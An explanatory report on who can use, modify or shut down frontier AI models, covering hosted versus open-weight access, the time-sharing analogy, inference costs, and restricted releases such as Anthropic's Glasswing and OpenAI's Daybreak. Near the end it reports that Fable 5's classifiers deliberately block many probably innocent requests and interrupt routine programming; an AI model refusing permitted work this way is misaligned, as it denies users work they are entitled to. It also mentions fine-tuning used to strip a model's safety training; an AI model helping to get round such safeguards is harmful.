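# Centralised and Distributed Access to Frontier AI: Who Can Use, Change or Shut Down the Most Capable Systems

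## What renting a frontier model means, and who can use, change or stop it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples, and almost none of the people who use them have a copy. The model runs in a data centre that a large company owns or rents. Users send it text, images or files and receive its output over a network, much as people in the 1960s used terminals to share one expensive mainframe. They pay to use the model, which stays with the company that runs it.

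The company keeps the model's weights, a very large file of numbers that were adjusted during training until the output was good. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it. Running a trained model is called inference. The organisation that trains a model is its developer, and the organisation that runs it and sells or grants access is the provider. Often one company is both, but many customers get a developer's model from a separate provider.

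Three questions matter to people who come to depend on such a model: who can use it to get output, who can change its weights or the instructions and filters around them, and who can stop it, for one user or for everyone.

At the start of December 2026, three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead the field. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models on a common set of tests, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The order is different on Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of anonymous models. Google held the first three places there in the week to 22 November, Meta was fourth and Fable 5.2 seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly rankings report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. As IT之家 points out, the votes measure preference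 rather than ability, so the tests are the better guide to capability.

Chinese developers matter here because several of them publish their models' weights, although the best-placed Chinese model on Arena, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, came only 22nd. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its tests in October, the best models that anyone could download, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32, while the leader at the time, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. Even Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 36. The gap depends a good deal on the choice of tests, though. Counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, it was 12 points on the revised tests, up from 3 on the previous version.

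### One request, from a laptop to a data centre and back

When an accountant types a question to Claude, her laptop does very little of the work. Her browser sends the text to Anthropic's servers with a credential that identifies her account. The chat window uses an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program can request a service from another over a network. A business can write its own software to call the same API directly. The servers first check that the account is valid and within its usage limits. Anthropic grants the account on its own terms and can suspend it.

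The request next goes through safety filters, programs that screen requests, and later the answers, for uses that the provider forbids. The provider writes these filters and can tighten or loosen them without changing the weights. A router then sends the request to a group of servers running a copy of the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes this stage in unusual detail. Claude is too large for a single chip, so Anthropic spreads it across tens of chips or more. The chips compute a probability for each word that could come next, discard the very unlikely ones, pick one of the rest at random, weighted by probability, add it to the text and repeat. The finished answer then goes back to the laptop.

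Anthropic published that account because its system for serving the model had gone wrong. In August 2025 a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer documents. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change to load balancing it reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Answers got worse although nobody had changed the weights. Users complained but could not inspect the service, and Anthropic's own engineers were slow to find the cause, partly because the company's privacy rules limit when they may read customers' conversations. A customer who rents a model therefore also depends on routing code, filters and settings, all of which the provider can change from one day to the next, on purpose or by mistake.

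Anthropic controls its models' weights, filters and accounts, but it does not own most of the chips they run on. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that cloud firms own the data centres and processors. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases from these firms and others, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. OpenAI also rents its hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. The AI divisions of Google and Meta presumably run mostly on their parent companies' machines. Hardware ownership has become more concentrated, and by Epoch AI's count Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing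 capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Some of these suppliers also compete with the developers they supply. Google provides Anthropic with chips and cloud capacity while developing Gemini. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google, Epoch AI reports. The Anthropic contract is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and either side can cancel it, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as cited by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter. Epoch AI also counts roughly $35 billion of debt for the purchase of Google-designed chips that Anthropic leases. Much of that debt has conditional backing from the chipmaker Broadcom in case Anthropic stops paying. A chip owner could therefore reduce the supply of Claude, though Anthropic uses enough suppliers that no single one could easily end it.

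The accountant's employer could instead have bought Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Her account would then be with Amazon, and either company could cut her off. Anthropic sells Claude through the three largest cloud platforms, run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI's models also run on partners' clouds, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the developer earns a smaller share of the revenue from such sales. The choice of provider can also affect the quality of the answers. The August routing error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock.

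### Six forms of access

Access to a model can range from use only inside the company that developed it to downloadable weights, with public apps and APIs in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a scale of sharing options, with examples: an app only (the image generator Midjourney v7), an API (Claude 4), an API that also lets customers adjust the model (GPT-5), and downloadable weights (Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1).

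In internal deployment, only the developer's own staff use the model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that this may be a stage on the way to release or may be permanent. A developer can then give access to trusted partners, which are organisations it selects to use the model before, or instead of, the public. This stage can be brief. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got the model on launch day, and OpenAI promised it within days to paying ChatGPT users and to customers of its API and Amazon's cloud. The accountant has this kind of public access.

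Some providers also offer fine-tuning, which is extra training of an existing model on a customer's own examples. The adjusted weights stay on the provider's machines. Other developers give a customer the weights under licence, to run on hardware the customer chooses. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, although the training data and code often stay private. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a family of small models offered in several of these ways. Anyone may download the smallest. The larger ones are mainly for use through an API, and an organisation can host one itself only in select cases, after a review of its security and plans.

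| Form of access | Who can use the model | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer | The developer |
| Selected partners | The staff and the chosen organisations | The developer | The developer, for one partner or all |
| Public app or API | Anyone whose account the provider accepts | The developer; users only write instructions | The developer or provider, for one account or all |
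| Fine-tuning through an API | Customers whom the provider accepts | The developer; customers adjust their own version | The developer or provider, for one version or all |
| Weights hosted by a customer | The customer and whomever it admits | The customer, within its licence | The customer; the developer by legal action |
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone with hardware and skill | Each holder, for its own copy only |

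The first three rows differ in who can use the model but hardly in who controls it. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor usage, limit its rate, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. Researchers call the use of a controlled interface for these purposes structured access. A developer that publishes the weights loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy.

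Fine-tuning through an API lets customers change a model substantially. One research team that Toh and Jain cite used it to remove a closed model's safety training. The provider can still detect such a job and withdraw the result, because the altered weights never leave its servers. Once a customer hosts the weights, the developer's means of stopping the model are mostly legal. It can end the licence and sue, but unless it built in a technical lock, the model will keep running until the customer turns it off.

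"Anyone" in the last row also needs qualifying. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, separates availability from accessibility. A downloadable model is of little use to a person without the hardware or skill to run it, whereas a closed model with a simple chat window can reach many people. Many users of open-weight models therefore rent them too. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes how Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3-32B under a permissive licence while its cloud business charges for hosting and fine-tuning the model. Unlike the accountant, a customer of that service could take the published weights to another host if Alibaba closed the account. However, *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that developers tend to publish a lightweight or older version of their leading model, or to publish it late.

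### Three things that can be concentrated

People can disagree about whether AI is centralised because they are measuring different things. The researcher Richard Ngo proposed describing the coming rise in AI capability as more or less "concentrated". In *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, Matthew Barnett replied that the word was too vague and separated its meanings. Development is concentrated if a few organisations produce most of the leading models, which one could measure by their share of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs. Service provision is concentrated if few companies host models and offer them to users. Control is concentrated if few people decide which tasks AI systems perform, what goes into them and how they are fine-tuned.

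Development and provision can be separate: one company developed Qwen3-32B, but any company with the hardware can offer it. OpenAI both develops the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, but each user decides what the model works on. Barnett judged that development was clearly concentrating, that provision probably was too, and that control remained spread among a large number of users. Control mattered to him because he feared that all powerful AI systems might come to act as one agent with one goal, which he thought much less likely while many people were using the systems for different tasks.

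A reader objected that the three form a chain, in which whoever holds the hardware and software can cut everyone else off, and expected them to do so once AI began to advance very fast. In reply, Barnett compared a rented AI with a rented server from Amazon. Amazon has the final say over the machine if there is a conflict, but it depends on customers' payments and cannot use all its servers itself, so it gives customers wide freedom over what they run. Contracts and law could strengthen the customer's position, as they do for bank depositors. He granted that control might look dispersed but turn out not to be, for instance if a government nationalised AI.

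Anthropic's accounts lend this some support. Herrera and Kahn report that about $13.1 billion of its $16.28 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by use, and that much of the revenue comes under contracts that let customers leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay a large part of its cloud bill regardless. This gives the company strong reason not to antagonise the people who rent from it. But the protection lasts only as long as serving customers is the best use of the chips. A developer whose model could earn or achieve more by working for the developer alone would no longer have that reason, which is roughly the situation the objector had in mind. The control Barnett describes is also mainly the power to use a model, with some power to adjust it. The companies that run a hosted model keep the final power to change or stop it.

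People who favour central hosting for the most capable systems argue that somebody can watch a hosted model, correct it and, if necessary, withdraw it from everyone at once. Toh and Jain would have regulatory bodies decide who gets access to it. People who favour distributed holding point out that few parties have these powers. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) observes that only a handful of firms and states have the hardware to train frontier models, and he counts withholding weights as a way of governing people, on a par with written rules. If many independent parties hold working copies, no small group can decide for everyone else what AI may do and who may have it.

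## The 1960s time-sharing computer and the question whether AI will become personal

Whether many independent parties ever hold working copies of the best models depends partly on how much it costs to run one. In the 1960s people shared mainframes, and about twenty years later many of them had their own desktop computers. Some people expect AI to follow the same path. Others expect people to keep sharing AI systems, mostly because of how the hardware works.

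### Thirty people on one computer

An IBM 7094, one of the fastest computers of the mid-1960s, cost about $3.5 million, according to *The Compatible Time Sharing System (1961–1973)* (Walden and Van Vleck, 2011). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) got its big machines from IBM on generous terms, but in the early 1960s it could use them for only one eight-hour shift a day. About forty other New England colleges shared the second shift, and IBM kept the third. IBM's president raced yachts, and the company used some of its time to calculate racing handicaps. Whenever that job came in, the operators had to stop whatever the computer was doing and run it.

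Before time-sharing, programmers handed in their work on punched cards, an operator ran the jobs one at a time, and the programmers came back later for the printout. If a program had a mistake in it, the programmer had to correct it and submit it again. In November 1961 Fernando Corbató, Marjorie Daggett and Robert Daley demonstrated an alternative at MIT, the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS). A supervisor program stayed in the computer's memory, let one user's program run for a moment, copied it out to tape and loaded the next. Because people type slowly and stop to think, each user could feel that the machine was theirs. John McCarthy, who had proposed such a system at MIT in 1959, defined time-sharing in his *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983) as a system that lets each user behave as though in sole control of a computer.

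The first version of CTSS served four terminals. *The Computer Utility and the Community*, by the project's director (Fano, 1967), reported that by 1967, with disks in place of tape, each of MIT's two machines could serve about 30 people at once and usually answered a short request within a few seconds. The people who ran CTSS had some of the powers of today's AI providers. They gave each group of users a quota of computer time, and a monitoring program cut the number of users when the load grew too heavy. But users had more influence over the system than a ChatGPT customer has. They had written more than half of its roughly 100 commands, and an editorial board reviewed users' commands before adding them for everyone. Any user could also stop the machine, because one faulty instruction froze it for everyone. Walden and Van Vleck describe how a user did this on purpose in 1966 because the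 system had begun to show everyone's passwords to each person who logged in.

In a 1961 speech quoted in MIT Technology Review's *The Cloud Imperative* (2011), McCarthy said that "computing may someday be organized as a public utility." Subscribers would pay only for the capacity they used, and some would sell services to others. MIT designed its next system, Multics, for this purpose. It was to run day and night like the telephone or power network, according to *Introduction and Overview of the Multics System*. Fano thought it unclear whether computer utilities would become monopolies. A new computer utility, unlike a new electricity company, would not need to lay its own lines, because customers could reach it by telephone. AI providers do not need their own lines either, because they all reach their customers over the internet.

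### The computer on the desk

Computers then became cheap enough for smaller organisations, such as a laboratory or factory, to buy their own. The manufacturer DEC priced its PDP-8 minicomputer at $18,000, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Price is Right*, and by 1970 a later version cost $6,500. Sharing continued at first, and the museum notes that Carnegie Mellon University used a PDP-8 for inexpensive time-sharing.

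The personal computer ended time-sharing, at least as an industry. Time-sharing companies charged $10 to $20 an hour, and a regular user might run up $300 a month, according to the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly's *The Rise, Fall, and Resurrection of Software as a Service* in Communications of the ACM. A personal computer would pay for itself in well under a year. It also responded instantly and needed no telephone connection. The industry collapsed around 1983–84, though a few firms survived for a while as consumer networks such as CompuServe. The owner of a personal computer could use it at any hour and change its software, and nobody else could switch it off.

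By 2009, when Campbell-Kelly was writing, remote computing had returned as "the cloud". Communication had become almost free, while servers had become complicated and expensive to maintain, so renting now made more economic sense than owning. He expected that owning could become the better choice again. Predictions in this area have a poor record. McCarthy (1978), in *Mass Personal Computing Requires Communications and Data Bases*, thought that the stand-alone personal computer would mostly "remain a toy", because the useful applications, such as ordering tickets, paying bills and reading library books, all needed a connection. He was wrong about the 1980s but largely right about later decades.

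### Karpathy's analogy and Thompson's doubts

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had also led AI at Tesla, applied this history to language models in *Software is Changing (Again)*, a June 2025 talk at the start-up investor Y Combinator. He compared a language model to a new kind of operating system in a "1960s-ish era". He argued that language models are still so expensive to run that they have to run in central data centres, while everyone else uses a thin client, a device that does little more than send requests and show the results. Sharing makes sense because no single person could keep such a computer busy. He said the personal computing revolution had not happened yet.

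Karpathy thought AI might become personal. In his own notes on the talk, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, he wrote that models are distributed like utilities "(for now)". *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) lists the early signs he pointed to, which were Exo Labs' software, which links several home computers to run one model, and Apple's MLX, which runs models on Apple's own chips. Karpathy also saw a difference from the 1960s, when computers went to governments and large organisations first. Language models reached ordinary consumers before most institutions had worked out what to do with them, which makes the dependence much wider. *Talk*, a set of notes on the speech, reports that he compared an outage at a leading provider to a brownout, a drop in the power supply.

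The technology analyst Ben Thompson draws a different lesson from the same history in *Thin Is In*, a 2026 essay in Stratechery. Thick clients, computers that do the work themselves, beat terminals in the 1980s and again in the 1990s, when Sun Microsystems tried to sell a cheap "network computer" that depended on a server. Personal computer prices were falling so fast that Sun's machine saved buyers little. Thompson thinks AI is different, partly because of its interface. A chatbot needs only a text box and works about as well on the cheapest phone as on an expensive computer. An AI agent, which carries out whole tasks by itself, needs even less from the user's device.

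Thompson's other reasons concern hardware. As long as more computing power and memory give better results, work will go to large data centres, which have the most of both. Such equipment is also so expensive that it makes sense to keep it busy and spread the cost over millions of users. Thompson grants that local use has one attraction, since the owner pays only for electricity. He also grants that thick clients could make a comeback, but he expects many people to have built their working habits around the cloud by then.

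The personal computer has lost two of its old advantages, because network connections are now cheap and sending a question to a data centre takes little time compared with producing the answer. People who run AI on their own computers still get privacy, can work offline, and are not subject to a provider's decisions. For most people, the choice between their own computer and a provider's will probably depend on cost, as it did in 1983.

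### What it costs to serve one person or a hundred

A model's weights have to be in memory close to the processors while it runs. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) considers Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, on a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model is old and fairly small by current standards, but its simple design makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Its 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, which is more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100 but well within the server's 640.

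Speed depends on how fast the chips can read that memory. A model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each new token the chips must go through all 140 gigabytes again. Together they can read about 27 terabytes a second. One pass therefore takes about five thousandths of a second, and a single user can get at most about 190 tokens a second. *The qs Inequality* (2026) puts this into a formula:

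time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory-reading time) + waiting time

The waiting time is the time the chips lose while data passes between them. With a single user, reading data takes almost 300 times as long as the arithmetic, so the processors are idle nearly all the time.

A provider can use that idle capacity by batching, which means running many users' requests through the model together. The chips read each weight once and apply it to every user's next token. *Inference economics of language models* supposes a company that gives each user 70 tokens a second while using 15% of the server's arithmetic capacity. A token takes about 140 billion operations, two for each weight, and the server can do about 7,900 trillion a second. At 15% of capacity, the server produces roughly 8,500 tokens a second, enough for about 120 people at once. If the server costs $20 an hour, a round figure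 assumed for illustration, the costs are as follows.

| Use of the server | Tokens per second, all users together | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 120 users at 70 tokens a second each | 8,400 | $0.66 |
| One user, non-stop, at the highest possible speed | 190 | $29 |
| One user, non-stop, at 70 tokens a second | 70 | $79 |
| One accountant who needs 20,000 tokens a day | 0.23 on average | $24,000 |

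The accountant keeps the server busy for less than five minutes a day and pays for the rest of the day as well.

Batching is better value than time-sharing was. CTSS users took turns, so thirty people together got no more computing out of the machine than one busy person could have. By Fano's account, CTSS used the processor about as efficiently as an ordinary installation did, and cost roughly 50% more because of the extra equipment. It saved users' time, whereas batching raises the output of the hardware itself, in this example at least 44 times.

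Memory limits how many people can share the server. The server must also store data about each conversation, and users cannot normally share this data. For Llama 3 70B, it takes up about a third of a megabyte per token. The server has 500 gigabytes of memory left after loading the weights, which gives each of 120 users room for about 12,000 tokens. An agent working through a large collection of files may need many times that, which leaves room for fewer users.

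Most of today's large open-weight models also have a different design, called a mixture of experts, which has many separate blocks of weights (the experts) and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, choosing 8 out of 256 experts at each layer. Users can share a read only when their tokens need the same expert. *The qs Inequality* gives the average number of users sharing an expert as *Bk/E*, where *B* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* the number of experts per token and *E* the total number of experts. With 120 users, that is 120 × 8 / 256, or fewer than four. To average 120 users per expert, a provider would need 3,840 requests at once. The largest providers have that many but a small host may not, so this design adds to the advantage of large providers.

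But it also helps people who run the model at home. Compressing DeepSeek-R1 to four bits per weight lowers its quality somewhat and shrinks it to about 336 gigabytes, of which the computer has to read only about 19 to produce each token. A desktop that reads its memory at 800 gigabytes a second could in principle produce about 40 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The difficulty is having enough memory to hold all 336 gigabytes.

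The time-sharing industry ended because owning a computer became cheaper than renting time on one, but renting AI now costs less than running it at home. At 66 cents per million tokens, $3,000 pays for about 4.5 billion tokens. A $3,000 home computer producing 40 tokens a second would have to run day and night for more than three and a half years to match that, and its owner would also have to pay for electricity. The difference is smaller in practice because providers charge more than their running costs, especially for their best models. Even so, owning would be cheaper only if the provider's margin were very large or the owner used the computer very heavily.

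### Training costs and the number of developers

These figures exclude training, which a developer pays for before it has any customers and which costs the same however many people later use the model. If training costs *F*, a year's service costs *c* per customer and there are *N* customers, the developer has to recover *F/N + c* from each. A $1 billion training run works out at $1,000 per customer with a million customers and $10 with a hundred million. A developer with more customers can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model.

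*Neural Network Effects*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, argues on these grounds that the market could tip towards one firm or a few. It describes fierce competition in October 2024, when fourteen companies had models better than the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering their running costs. But training already cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the computing power that went into frontier models had been growing about fourfold a year. The article adds that users get used to one system and are slow to leave, and that a leading developer might use its own AI to build the next model faster than its rivals can.

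Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The $10 billion includes the cost of serving customers as well as training, so it overstates the barrier to a new developer, but few companies could raise even part of it.

High training costs favour a small number of developers but not a small number of providers, since anyone can run an open-weight model without paying for its training. The developer then has to earn the money back another way, as Alibaba does by selling hosting. INET's fourteen companies also show how quickly a level of capability can spread. GPT-4 had no equal when it came out, but nineteen months later many firms could offer something better.

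### Cheaper capability, scarcer memory

Prices have fallen quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. The earlier estimates it cites vary widely. One team put the yearly fall at about 24-fold on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another, and a second team found falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance.

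A falling price alone does not bring AI into the home, because renting becomes cheaper too. Local use depends more on developers continuing to fit the same ability into smaller models. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. That finding is about a year old, and the frontier has moved a long way since. The measures were mostly exam questions and users' votes, which need less memory than long agent tasks. Still, if the lag stays close to a year, someone with a good home computer can expect to run something like last year's best model on many tasks.

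The shortage of memory chips makes it harder for people to run AI on their own computers. Memory manufacturers have turned to the high-bandwidth memory that AI data centres buy, leaving less for everything else. Buyers of home computers are competing for memory with companies that can spread its cost over millions of customers. Stratechery quotes a Bloomberg report that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or even 2029, and that the Chinese phone maker Oppo had cut its shipment forecast by as much as 20%. Bloomberg expected the shortage to get worse.

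Manufacturers will presumably build more factories, and shortages of this kind have ended before. Thompson's point about habits is harder to dismiss. Data centres are also improving fastest at the work that needs the most memory, such as running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Who controls the software for local models

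Someone with a downloaded model and a computer with enough memory still needs a program to run it. One of the most widely used is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's first LLaMA models on ordinary computers. It stores weights in compressed form, often with four bits each, so that a model with 7 billion weights fits into about 4 gigabytes. Popular apps for local AI, such as Ollama and LM Studio, depend on it.

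Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, traced who had made 7,681 changes that the project had accepted by March 2026. Individual contributors made about 65% of the changes in the early quarters and about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took over more of the work. Chip makers worked hard to make their own products run well. Nvidia's engineers at first contributed almost nothing to the project's code for Vulkan, a standard meant to work on any manufacturer's graphics chips, but by 2026 they were making about half of the changes to it. One of their changes added support for a feature that only Nvidia's hardware has.

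Model developers, by contrast, did little. Among the 69 model families with at least five accepted changes, the median developer had contributed nothing to the code that runs its own models. The core team and volunteers did most of that work. In February 2026 the core team, including Gerganov, joined Hugging Face, which runs the main website for downloading open-weight models. The code remains free to copy and modify, but Hugging Face now employs the people who maintain the program, hosts most of the models that people load into it, and has written tools that convert models to the program's format. Lee and colleagues conclude that running models at home widens participation while giving chip makers and Hugging Face new influence over which models are easy to run and on what hardware.

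"Captured" in the paper's title is a strong word for this. A count of accepted changes shows who did the work, but the paper acknowledges that the count does not directly measure how much anyone uses the result or how much it matters strategically. Anyone who dislikes Hugging Face's decisions can take the code and develop it separately, and the company cannot switch off a model already running on somebody's computer. It could still be slow to support a new model, or make one source of models more convenient than another. Personal computer owners depended on Microsoft in a similar way, because by the 1990s Windows was the only platform that many network administrators wanted to deal with. Even so, computer owners were much freer than the customers of a time-sharing company.

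### What could become personal

The personal computer only had to be good enough for letters and spreadsheets, at a price that a household or small office could pay. Large organisations kept using mainframes and other large machines for other work. Karpathy's analogy with AI holds best for everyday tasks like these. Drafting a letter or summarising a report does not get harder from year to year, so a model that was at the frontier when released may later do such work on a computer that its user owns. The user can then run, change or stop the model without asking anyone, even if a rented model would be cheaper per answer.

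Thompson currently has the stronger argument for frontier models. The strongest models need more memory than individuals can afford, batching makes shared hardware far more productive, and only a few companies can pay for the training. Demand for the best available model also seems unlikely to run out the way demand for a faster word processor did. For example, a company looking for flaws in its software wants a model at least as good as the one an attacker might use, so last year's model may not be good enough.

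## Claude Mythos: a developer chooses who may use its strongest model

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The company thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that attackers could do serious damage with it before anyone repaired them. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, it offered the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, so that they could search their own code for flaws first.

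Mythos is a general-purpose model. The programme's main page, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, attributes the model's skill in security to its skill in programming, because a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find weak points in it. If that is right, any developer whose models keep getting better at programming will face the same decision about who may use them.

Much of the evidence for the model's ability comes from outsiders, though Anthropic chose which results to report. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulations of a multistep cyberattack. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Mythos also found a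 flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices, and wrote an attack that would let a criminal put up a perfect imitation of a bank's website.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme "a fantastic PR move" and said it was simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He also objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic says that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos leads in finding the most sophisticated ones and in exploiting them. The British simulations test the ability to carry out an attack, so Anthropic could be right that Mythos is better at exploiting flaws even if Schneier is right that it is no better at finding them.

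### Fifty organisations, then two hundred

The named launch partners were the cloud companies Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. None of them needed the weights, because they used Mythos through Anthropic's API or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits towards these bills and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

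In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. The main criterion was how many people a major attack on an organisation could affect, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners the number was more than 100 million.

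A hospital that writes some of its own software would be unlikely to qualify on that basis, although it would benefit when a partner fixed a product it used. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the best security tools available. By June it had admitted about 200, at most one in a thousand of these.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

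OpenAI had held back a model seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with several plausible paragraphs, and published only a small version. It feared that people would use the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was one of the researchers behind GPT-2. OpenAI published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two Brown University graduates had trained and published their own copy, with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. It is hard to tell whether the nine-month delay prevented any misuse, since people who wanted fake text may have had easier ways to get it.

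After OpenAI published GPT-2's weights, it could not control how people used them. In June 2020 it therefore kept GPT-3's weights private and offered the model through an API, at first only to people it accepted from a waiting list. It reviewed customers' applications and could cut off anyone who misused the model, and it also wanted the revenue from the API. OpenAI had worried most about political disinformation, but in 2022 it reported that the misuse it had found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. By then it had dropped the waiting list. Other developers took longer to match GPT-3 than they had taken to match GPT-2. In July 2022 the research project BigScience published the weights of BLOOM, a model of about the same size as GPT-3.

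The researcher Toby Shevlane described the general method in *Structured Access* (2022). To keep dangerous abilities out of wide circulation while letting people use the harmless ones, a developer must restrict what users can do with the model and prevent them from getting around the restrictions by altering or reconstructing it. Most frontier models now reach the public this way. Reconstruction has become a practical worry because a competitor can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, a technique called distillation.

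Glasswing was a stricter version of the same method, since Anthropic chose both the users and the uses. Anthropic also had better grounds for restricting access than OpenAI had in 2019, because it had found thousands of specific software flaws, while OpenAI was guessing what people might do with fluent text. Both developers could expect their lead to be short. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards.

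### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI responded to Glasswing on 12 May with Daybreak. DIGIT's *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak* says it builds on an existing programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's programme but still carefully restricted. OpenAI divided access into three tiers: ordinary GPT-5.5 for general use, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for vetted security workers, and a specialised model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. ITPro reported that OpenAI planned only a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

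Anthropic had at first withheld the whole of Mythos, even for ordinary work such as an accountant's spreadsheets. OpenAI let everyone use its general model and vetted only people who wanted help with security work. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also offered defenders $1 billion in credits, ten times what Anthropic had promised.

Daybreak's partners may also build the models into products they sell. In August, OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) presented this as a way to reach many more organisations, since a company can benefit from the model through a security firm it already pays. OpenAI still decides which firms can do this, and it warns applicants that expressing interest does not guarantee a place or access to a model.

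### One model behind two names

On 9 June Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. The two are the same underlying model and differ in their safeguards, mainly the safety filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers.

When a Fable 5 user asks about hacking, the classifiers stop Fable from answering and pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The user gets Opus's answer and a notice of the switch. At launch, the same applied to most requests about biology and chemistry, and to suspected distillation. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. It lifted the restrictions on security work for Glasswing partners. It also planned a version for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry restrictions but keep the security ones.

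This let Anthropic sell its strongest model to everyone while still limiting access to its dangerous capabilities. Both versions cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. But customers had to let Anthropic keep all their traffic for 30 days to look for misuse, even if they used the model through another company's cloud.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably innocent, so that an attacker who gets slightly past its classifiers still gets nothing dangerous. The company made this safety margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. After the US government forced it to withdraw both models for part of June, it added a classifier that interrupts routine programming even more often.

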